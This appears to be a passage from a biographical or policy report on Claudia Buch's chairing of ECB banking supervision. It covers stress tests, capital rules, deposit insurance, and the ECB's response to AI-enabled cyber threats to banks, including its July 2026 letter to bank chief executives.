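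"Next-level supervision", which the ECB launched in 2025, extends the approach from the SREP to licensing, inspections, stress tests and the approval of banks' internal models. *Bank resilience and sustainable growth* (Buch, 2026) reports that the ECB can now decide on simple capital transactions in about a week. The ECB is also dropping around 40 of its more than 100 guidance documents, has cut the extra reporting it requires for the SREP by about 20%, and will halve the number of data points in the next EU-wide stress test. It still tells banks about minor faults but mostly leaves the follow-up to their own procedures.

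In the SREP results of November 2026, the ECB imposed new corrective measures on 78 banks, and the number of new measures fell by about half in a year, as the Austrian magazine trend reported in *EZB* (2026). A third of the new measures concerned credit risk and almost a quarter concerned internal governance. The fall is at least partly due to supervisors leaving more minor faults to the banks, though banks may also have fewer faults than before. The ECB says that it now gives priority to serious weaknesses and will enforce corrections if necessary. Whether this amounts to the "critical mindset" that Buch called for in 2023 depends on how the ECB handles those serious cases, which cannot be judged from the totals.

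The overall CET1 requirement and guidance rises only slightly, from 11.2% of risk-weighted assets in 2026 to 11.3% in 2027. The ECB also set binding requirements for 14 banks on the leverage ratio, which compares capital with total assets without weighting them for risk. According to the ECB (2026), banks' combined CET1 ratio was 15.99% in the first quarter of 2026, well above the CET1 target, and 2.18% of their loans were non-performing. National CET1 ratios ranged from 13.67% in Spain to 23.44% in Lithuania.

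### Evidence-based supervision

Buch wants supervisors to evaluate their own work in much the way that her FSB working group evaluated the too-big-to-fail reforms. In December 2025 Buch described evidence-based supervision as a cycle of four steps:

1. Start from the objective that legislators have set, which is to keep banks safe and sound.
2. Choose indicators of progress. Some describe the banks, such as capital, liquidity and the quality of governance. Others describe the supervisors, such as how quickly they decide and how much data they ask for.
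3. Take action, from informal persuasion to binding orders and enforcement.
4. Evaluate the intended and unintended results, and use them to set the next priorities.

She called this cycle "highly stylised" and acknowledged that the ECB cannot fully evaluate everything it does. Some of what makes a bank safe, such as the quality of its management, is hard to measure precisely, so supervisors still have to use judgement. A bank's results also depend on many things besides supervision.

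It is hard to tell how much the SSM has contributed to the fall in non-performing loans. On average, about 10% of euro area bank loans were non-performing in 2015, and in some countries the share was as high as 50%. The average is now around 2%. Buch credits regulation, supervision and better risk management, but also government and central bank support for households and firms, which kept loan losses from rising during the pandemic and the energy crisis. Separating these causes would require a comparison with similar banks that had the support but not the supervision. The ECB has no such comparison group because it supervises all the largest banks in the euro area.

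Better data could still help with narrower questions. The ECB has started a pilot project that gives outside researchers access to anonymised data on individual banks, which was very hard to obtain when Buch was an academic. It also has a separate internal function that compares how supervisors have treated different banks. This comparison could reveal whether one team is much more lenient than another towards similar faults, without measuring the effect of supervision as a whole.

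### The reverse stress test

Buch uses the term "risk assessment paradox" for a problem with forecasting losses. Most models rely on past data, so they become less useful just when conditions change and supervisors most need to look ahead.

In an ordinary stress test, supervisors apply the same hypothetical recession to every bank and calculate the losses. The EU-wide test in 2025 used a scenario of trade conflict and weak growth. Banks' losses were larger than in the 2023 test, but their capital fell by less, mainly because they entered the scenario with higher profits. In at least one of the scenario's three years, 24 banks' capital fell far enough to trigger automatic limits on dividends. A common scenario makes banks comparable, but it can miss what would hurt a particular bank most, because a lender to shipping companies and a mortgage bank have different worst cases.

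In 2026 the ECB therefore reversed the procedure. It told 110 banks to assume that their CET1 ratio would fall by at least 3 percentage points, work out which geopolitical events could cause such a loss, and say how they would respond. The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) justifies this figure by citing the median fall, around 2.25 to 2.5 percentage points, in years over the past two decades when national banking sectors in the EU lost capital. Banks could assume changes in interest rates, but not new government support of the kind that had protected them in recent crises.

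A bank that started with a ratio of 16% would still have 13% at the end, more than the average requirement. The exercise therefore tested how well banks understood their risks but did not show whether they would survive them. It is also a poor guide to what is likely to happen, because the ECB asked for the scenarios most relevant to each bank, even if others were more probable.

Military conflicts, supply disruptions and sanctions were among the most common triggers. About a quarter of banks included a conflict in the Middle East, with the Strait of Hormuz closed to shipping. In most scenarios, the damage came mainly from loan defaults or a fall in interest income. The ECB found most of the scenarios plausible, but some banks needed extreme shocks to reach the 300 points. Such a bank may be very safe, or its model may understate the effect of shocks, which would worry supervisors because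 the model would also underestimate losses in a real crisis.

Several banks projected hardly any strain on their liquidity despite the heavy loss of capital, although the two have tended to occur together in the past. The median liquidity coverage ratio, which compares a bank's liquid assets with the money it could lose in 30 days of stress, fell from 186% to 163%, still far above the 100% minimum. Some banks also expected to keep growing through the crisis.

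In the scenarios, 59% of banks would suspend or cut dividends, 40% would sell loans or other assets, and 22% would issue new shares. No bank could see from its own plan how many others would do the same. One bank can sell a loan portfolio at a reasonable price, but if dozens try at once, there may be few buyers and prices will fall. The ECB therefore judged some of the plans too optimistic. The results do not change any bank's Pillar 2 guidance, but faults in a bank's modelling can count against it in the SREP and so raise its Pillar 2 requirement.

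### Do capital rules hold back lending?

Banks, business groups and some governments have pressed for lighter rules during Buch's term, mostly arguing that this would support growth. She rejects both deregulation and what she calls "de-supervision", and describes resilience and growth as "two sides of the same coin". While at the Bundesbank, she had argued for capital buffers on the same grounds. Buch (2025), in *The evidence is in*, noted that some participants in the debate, by contrast, see today's risks as a reason for larger capital buffers.

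Her main empirical claim is that capital does not limit lending today. Banks hold far more of it than they have to, and they pay around half of their profits to shareholders. If capital were scarce, she argues, they would keep more of those profits. Lower requirements might therefore lead to larger payouts and no extra loans. She also told Parliament in July 2026 that CET1 requirements were largely unchanged from 2019 (*Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*, 2026). In the ECB's lending survey for early 2026, banks reported granting credit somewhat more strictly, mainly because they were worried about the economy. They said their funding costs and balance sheets had a broadly neutral effect.

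The latest round of international rules, known as Basel III, also did not cause the shock some had feared. In March 2026, Buch put its average effect in 2025 at close to zero (Buch, 2026, *Hearing of the Committee on Economic and Monetary Affairs*). But parts of the rules are still being phased in, and the European Banking Authority estimated that the rules could raise requirements for Tier 1 capital, a slightly broader measure than CET1, by up to 8% by 2033. That estimate is an upper limit because it assumes banks do not adjust their business.

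The European Commission's *Competitiveness of the Banking Sector and the Single Market in Banking* (2026) makes the most substantial opposing case. It accepts that banks need to be resilient but describes the EU's approach as "often highly risk-averse" and calls for rules more open to measured risks. Unlike other jurisdictions, the EU applies the international standards to all of its more than 4,500 banks, and its authorities have added further requirements. A small local lender can face the costs of rules designed for a global bank. Large banks compete with rivals from countries that have delayed the same standards or departed from them. European firms also depend heavily on bank loans, so unnecessary costs to banks matter more than they would where firms borrow mainly from investors. BusinessEurope's *Competitive EU banking sector is essential to Europe's economic future* (2026) makes this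 point for employers, who want banks to lend at competitive prices.

Buch's figures do not fully answer this case. Banks' capital exceeds their requirements by more than four points, but they keep much of that gap on purpose, to stay clear of the limits on dividends, so not all of it is spare capacity. If a bank always wants to be four points above its requirement, raising the requirement by one point makes it find more capital or lend less. High payouts are also ambiguous, since they may mean either that there are few good borrowers or that the capital rules make some loans too unprofitable to grant. The survey is better evidence because banks report directly on their lending decisions, but it covers short-term changes and cannot show how much they would lend under permanently lower requirements.

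The research that Buch cites generally finds that, in the long run, better-capitalised banks lend more reliably. The case in the Commission's communication is stronger on complexity and fragmentation, where she largely agrees with it, than on the level of capital. She would merge some of the buffers that national authorities set and harmonise the methods behind them, but keep Pillar 2, the leverage ratio and the output floor. The Commission expects its changes to affect how much capital some banks need. Berrigan (2026), the Commission's director-general for financial services, announced legislative proposals for the first quarter of 2027, which will show how far the Commission is prepared to lower capital requirements.

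### Deposit insurance and cross-border banking

Buch has become noticeably more supportive of common deposit insurance. Each euro area country protects its depositors through a national scheme, and the ECB has long wanted a European one. German governments and banks have traditionally been sceptical, partly because German banks might end up paying for failures elsewhere. In the 2023 interview, as vice-president of the Bundesbank, Buch said a single scheme would be better "in an ideal world" but played down its importance. At her hearing that September, she favoured strengthening deposit protection as part of the banking union, the EU's project for common supervision, crisis management and deposit insurance. By 2026 she was calling for a European scheme to speed up market integration.

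The argument rests on what she calls the bank-sovereign nexus. Banks hold large amounts of their own government's bonds, and that government may have to rescue them. If either gets into trouble, it can drag down the other, as happened during the euro crisis. A national deposit insurance scheme is part of this link because savers may doubt it when both the banks and the government behind it are weak. In *The bank-sovereign nexus*, Buch (2026) judged that the link had weakened and was not an immediate concern. She wants to complete the banking union while that remains true.

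She also wants banking groups to be able to move capital and liquidity more freely between countries. A group that owns a bank in another member state must usually meet requirements for the whole group and again for that subsidiary. The Commission cites an ECB estimate that lifting the restrictions on liquidity would free about €230 billion of liquid assets. Governments of the countries where such subsidiaries operate have a reason to resist, because a parent bank in trouble might withdraw money from the subsidiary and leave local depositors and taxpayers with the losses. Buch accepts the change only with safeguards that guarantee transfers within the group in a crisis, including from the parent to the subsidiary.

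The euro area still lacks a single banking market, despite common rules for banks. Less than 2% of household deposits are held across borders, and cross-border loans make up about 16% of lending to companies. Buch attributes much of this to national differences in insolvency law, consumer protection and mortgage rules, and wants governments to harmonise them. Her early research on distance gives some reason to expect modest results, since a common insolvency law would make it easier to recover a bad loan abroad but not to assess the borrower before lending.

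## Supervising banks' use of artificial intelligence, 2024–2026

In a speech in Amsterdam in September 2026, Buch said that more than 90% of the banks that the ECB supervises directly used artificial intelligence (AI) tools and 85% used generative AI, the kind that writes text or computer code. The figures also appear in the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a paper for her meeting with the euro area's finance ministers on 9 November. Some banks use AI to judge whether a borrower will repay, the task at the centre of Buch's early research. Banks also use it to detect fraud, analyse documents and serve customers.

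These percentages do not distinguish a bank that uses AI only to summarise documents from one that relies on it to assess loans. In July, Buch told the European Parliament that over 40% of banks considered at least one use of AI highly relevant to their business, which is a better guide to how much AI matters to them.

In *Interview with Perspektiven der Wirtschaftspolitik*, Buch (2026) said the decisive question would be whether AI can improve the analysis of credit risk, since that is banks' core business. Her own research gives some reason for caution, since earlier technological advances had not clearly weakened the effect of distance on lending. Models that learn from past loans may also be least reliable when conditions change, the problem she calls the risk assessment paradox.

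### How AI moved up the agenda

In March 2024, less than three months after becoming chair, Buch (2024) asked in *Digital Finance* whether digital finance changes the trade-off between risk and resilience. In *Financial stability, supervision and regulation*, Buch (2025) expected AI to speed up the changes that digital technology had already brought to finance. In her December 2025 speech on evidence-based supervision, she discussed AI mainly as a tool for supervisors and researchers, and devoted much more of the text to geopolitical risk and the reform of supervision.

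The ECB included banks' use of AI in its supervisory priorities for 2026–2028. In a February 2026 speech on the subject, the ECB described AI as "not just another tool in the digital toolbox" because it affects business lines, control functions and strategy.

A new generation of models that could find and exploit flaws in software then made the subject urgent. On 26 May the ECB held a workshop for banks on the risks and which defences to strengthen first. A week later, journalists from the French newspaper *Les Echos* asked Buch about "the Mythos threat", a reference to Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic. In her statement to Parliament on 2 July, Buch discussed AI and cyber risk second, after geopolitics. The paper for the finance ministers in November opened with digital innovation and AI, describing them as both a source of competitiveness and a possible risk to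 financial stability.

The audience may partly explain that last step. The ministers had issued their own statement on digital finance in July, and the paper covers capital, public debt and company insolvencies before it returns to AI. But by then the ECB had asked every bank it directly supervises for a plan to deal with the most capable models, which it had not done a year earlier.

### Cyberattacks, shared suppliers and loans to AI firms

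Most of Buch's statements on AI in 2026 concern cyberattacks. In *Ihr Schreiben (QZ-010)*, a reply to Fabio De Masi, a German member of the European Parliament, Buch (2026) wrote that new AI models could make it quicker to find and exploit weaknesses in banks' IT systems and reduce the cost of each further attack. Attacks on banks had already become more frequent and more severe. She also told Parliament that attackers could target services that banks depend on, such as cloud computing, telecommunications, payment systems and electricity.

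Dependence on a few technology suppliers is dangerous even without a cyberattack. Suppose that each of 110 banks has a 1% chance of a serious IT outage in a given year. If they all use different suppliers and the outages are unrelated, about one bank a year has an outage, and ten in the same year would be extraordinarily rare. If they all depend on the same supplier, most years pass without an outage, but about once in 100 years all 110 banks have one at the same time. The risk to each bank is 1% in both cases, so a bank that looks only at its own risk sees no difference. In the May interview, Buch said that individual banks find such systemic risks difficult to assess and that supervision therefore has a central role.

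The banking granular residual from Buch's years in Tübingen would not capture an outage of this kind, because it subtracts whatever affects all the large banks equally. She later became concerned with these shared effects.

Banks that share a model can also get into trouble together without an outage. If many banks assess loans with the same model and it underestimates the risk of lending to hotels, they will all lend too much to hotels and take losses in the same downturn. In her reply to De Masi, Buch listed shared models, data and cloud infrastructure as ways AI could amplify existing weaknesses. Boris Vujčić, the ECB's vice-president, warned in November of growing dependence on a few technology providers, according to trend.at's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026).

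Euro area banks also lend to AI firms. The ECB estimates that they had committed about €62 billion to AI-related firms in the second quarter of 2026, or 1.2% of their total commitments to companies. Losing a tenth of that €62 billion would cost the banks €6.2 billion, or 0.12% of their total commitments to companies.

The estimate is rough because the ECB identifies AI-related firms by industry code. The codes cover chip makers, software developers and data centres, so they probably include some software firms that have little to do with AI. They also miss data centres that official statistics classify as real estate. The estimate leaves out indirect lending, including loans through special purpose vehicles, which are companies that investors set up to hold and finance particular assets.

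The larger danger may come through investment funds and other non-bank lenders, which can also finance AI firms and have close links to banks. The ECB's November paper warned that rising debt among AI-related firms and stress in private credit (lending by such funds outside the public markets) could eventually spill over to banks. It described banks' direct role in financing the AI supply chain as relatively minor but said they "would not be immune".

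### The letter of July 2026

On 7 July 2026 Buch wrote to the chief executives of the significant institutions. In the letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, Buch (2026) said she was writing because of the "unprecedented speed" with which new AI models could find software flaws and produce working attacks. She named no model or company, and described the change as a long-term shift that did not depend on any single tool. The same day, the European Systemic Risk Board, which she had advised as a professor, published a warning about systemic cyber risks from frontier AI models, the most capable models of their time.

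She also wrote that the risks were not entirely new, but that AI greatly increased their speed and scale. In a hypothetical case, a bank installs a software fix 20 days after its release and is safe because attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit the flaw. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the same bank is exposed for 18 days, even though the flaw is of a familiar kind.

For the same reason, Buch told banks to correct known weaknesses without delay. The ECB had found these through inspections, a cyber resilience stress test in 2024 and penetration tests, in which authorised testers imitate real attackers. The stress test had shown that banks generally had procedures for responding to and recovering from an attack. But in her July statement to Parliament, Buch reported weaknesses in basic protection, including how banks search for software flaws, control access to systems,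 separate networks and manage IT changes. The ECB had described these weaknesses in its 2025 SREP results, so they predate the models that prompted the letter.

Each bank had to submit an action plan to its supervisory team by 31 October. The plan had to set out concrete measures, money and staff, responsibilities and deadlines. The letter named six areas:

| Area | Time frame | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
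| Exposed systems | Short term | Know which systems outsiders can reach and protect those first |
| Software fixes | Short term | Find flaws and install fixes faster and in larger numbers |
| Monitoring | Short term | Notice attempted attacks earlier |
| Governance and suppliers | Short term | Check budgets, staffing and training, and whether suppliers can keep up |
| Layered defences and modern systems | Longer term | Limit the damage if outer defences fail, and replace outdated technology |
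| Response and recovery | Longer term | Rehearse severe attacks, restore services and share information with other banks |

The plans had to cover all six areas, but the detailed measures listed in the letter under each one were only for consideration. This suits banks with very different systems, but supervisors must then judge whether a bank with a modest plan is already well protected or simply unambitious.

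Some of the aims conflict. A faulty fix to a system that customers are using can cause an outage, so the letter asked banks to speed up urgent fixes while keeping their operations stable. It also encouraged them to consider using AI in their own defence, but only after assessing the risks and with human oversight. Using AI this way may make a bank more dependent on the few suppliers that Buch worries about.

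She assigned the main responsibility to the banks' boards and told them to reconsider their IT spending. In Parliament she had argued that banks could afford several years of investment because profits were high. The letter also asked banks to update their limits on acceptable risk, including measures of how often they install fixes. Supervisors could track these measures, which matters because a bank may go a year without a successful attack through luck alone.

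### DORA and the duties that the ECB postponed

Buch wrote in the letter that the requirements of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) remained valid, and she asked banks to assess the new threat in line with them. DORA, which has applied since 2025, requires banks to keep improving their management of IT and cyber risk and to monitor their suppliers. It also created an oversight framework for critical service providers.

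DORA is meant to capture outsourcing and its risks across different institutions, according to Buch, who noted that the suppliers can be AI firms. If each bank reported only on its own suppliers, nobody could see that 50 banks depended on the same one. Identifying this shared dependence does not remove it. The letter holds banks "fully accountable" for risks from services they outsource, although a medium-sized bank may have little influence over how quickly a global technology company repairs its software.

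The ECB moved the deadline for its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 to give banks time for the plans. It also offered to consider adjusting inspections and other supervisory work case by case, and said it might let banks delay corrections in less urgent areas if they needed the same IT staff. This fits Buch's wider effort to concentrate supervision on serious weaknesses. The drawback is that supervisors began reviewing the plans without new questionnaire answers.

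Buch announced a separate letter on quantum computers, which may one day break today's encryption. She wrote that replacing that encryption could take longer than responding to AI but had to start now.

On 9 November, nine days after the deadline, the ECB was still assessing the plans. It intends to compare them across banks, identify common gaps and tell the industry about good practices. The comparison could reveal patterns that no single plan can, such as many banks relying on the same supplier to help them recover.

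### Unequal access to the strongest models

Banks have an interest in using the strongest AI models themselves, because software that can find flaws for attackers can also help banks find and repair them first. In June, Bankenverband (2026), the association of Germany's private banks, pointed out that only a few companies provide these models. It warned that banks could become more dependent on individual providers outside the EU, and that the conditions for access, data protection and legal compliance were changing almost daily.

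In *Interview with Les Echos* (Buch, 2026), the journalists told Buch that European authorities feared European companies would be at a disadvantage to American ones over Mythos. Buch replied that she was in contact with her international counterparts and was making policymakers aware that the issue affected banks. She said the important thing was for banks to use existing technology and focus on protecting themselves.

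Her reply is reasonable for the weaknesses that supervisors have already found. A bank does not need a frontier model to control who can access its systems or separate its networks. But her reply does not address the objection about flaws that nobody has found yet. If an attacker has a stronger model than the bank, the attacker is more likely to find them first. Banks cannot solve this problem by spending more, because the providers and their governments can decide who gets access to the models.

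*Les Echos* also asked whether the ECB needed a new cyber stress test, since the last one came before Mythos. Buch said that none was on the agenda and that protecting banks and sharing knowledge came first. Her reason was that a new test would occupy many of the people who were supposed to be repairing known faults. Later that month, she told De Masi that the ECB recommended that banks instead test themselves against an AI-assisted attack scenario developed by the EU's framework for coordinating responses to systemic cyber incidents. Such self-tests can show a bank where it is unprepared, but they are less useful for comparing banks than a common test that supervisors check.

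### Why authorities do not use capital buffers against cyber risk

At the Bundesbank, Buch argued for larger capital buffers. In her reply to De Masi, however, she wrote that macroprudential authorities did not so far see the existing macroprudential tools (the rules and buffers that protect the financial system as a whole) as the most appropriate response to cyber risk.

She did not explain why, but a possible reason is that capital absorbs losses, whereas the first effect of a cyberattack may be that customers cannot make payments. A bank with a CET1 ratio of 16% can be as helpless in that situation as one with 12%, and releasing a capital buffer would not restore its computer systems.

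Capital would still help cover the resulting costs, such as compensation to customers and lost business. More importantly, macroprudential policy exists to address the kind of danger Buch describes, in which one failure hits many banks at once. The authorities recognise a risk to the whole system but deal with it mainly through individual banks, the oversight of suppliers and plans for coordination in a crisis. Her wording refers only to the tools available today, so it does not rule out a change. The Financial Stability Board was also consulting on sound practices for adopting AI at the time.

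### The ECB's own AI and data tools

The ECB began developing digital tools for supervisors in 2020, before Buch became chair, and has made them available to banking supervisors across Europe, according to Finadium's *ECB unveils suptech strategy for SSM digitalization*. In her December 2025 speech, Buch described four of them:

- Athena uses AI to analyse and translate large numbers of documents.
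- Agora brings supervisory data together in one system.
- Navi draws diagrams of who owns whom within banking groups.
- Gabi generates and refines large numbers of regression models for work such as stress testing.

Supervisors receive far more text from banks, across many countries and languages, than a team can easily read. Athena finds the relevant passages, so the team can spend more time judging them. Buch also thinks AI could be used to collect and classify research on regulation, which would make the evidence easier to use in policy debates.

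Gabi needs more careful handling. If supervisors test 1,000 unrelated variables at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will by chance appear to predict bank losses. Testing the models on data that Gabi has not used reduces this problem. Buch presents such tools as a way to test how robust an assessment is, which is safer than using them to choose the answer.

The ECB also uses AI to help check whether new members of banks' boards are suitable, a process that used to take around 100 days. The AI goes through candidates' CVs and makes a first assessment. Buch said that the ECB had shortened the process significantly, but did not say how much of the gain came from AI. The responsible staff still make the decision, and she said that AI cannot replace their judgement and experience. That safeguard works only if staff examine the file themselves, because busy reviewers have little reason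 to look for errors in a first assessment that is usually right.
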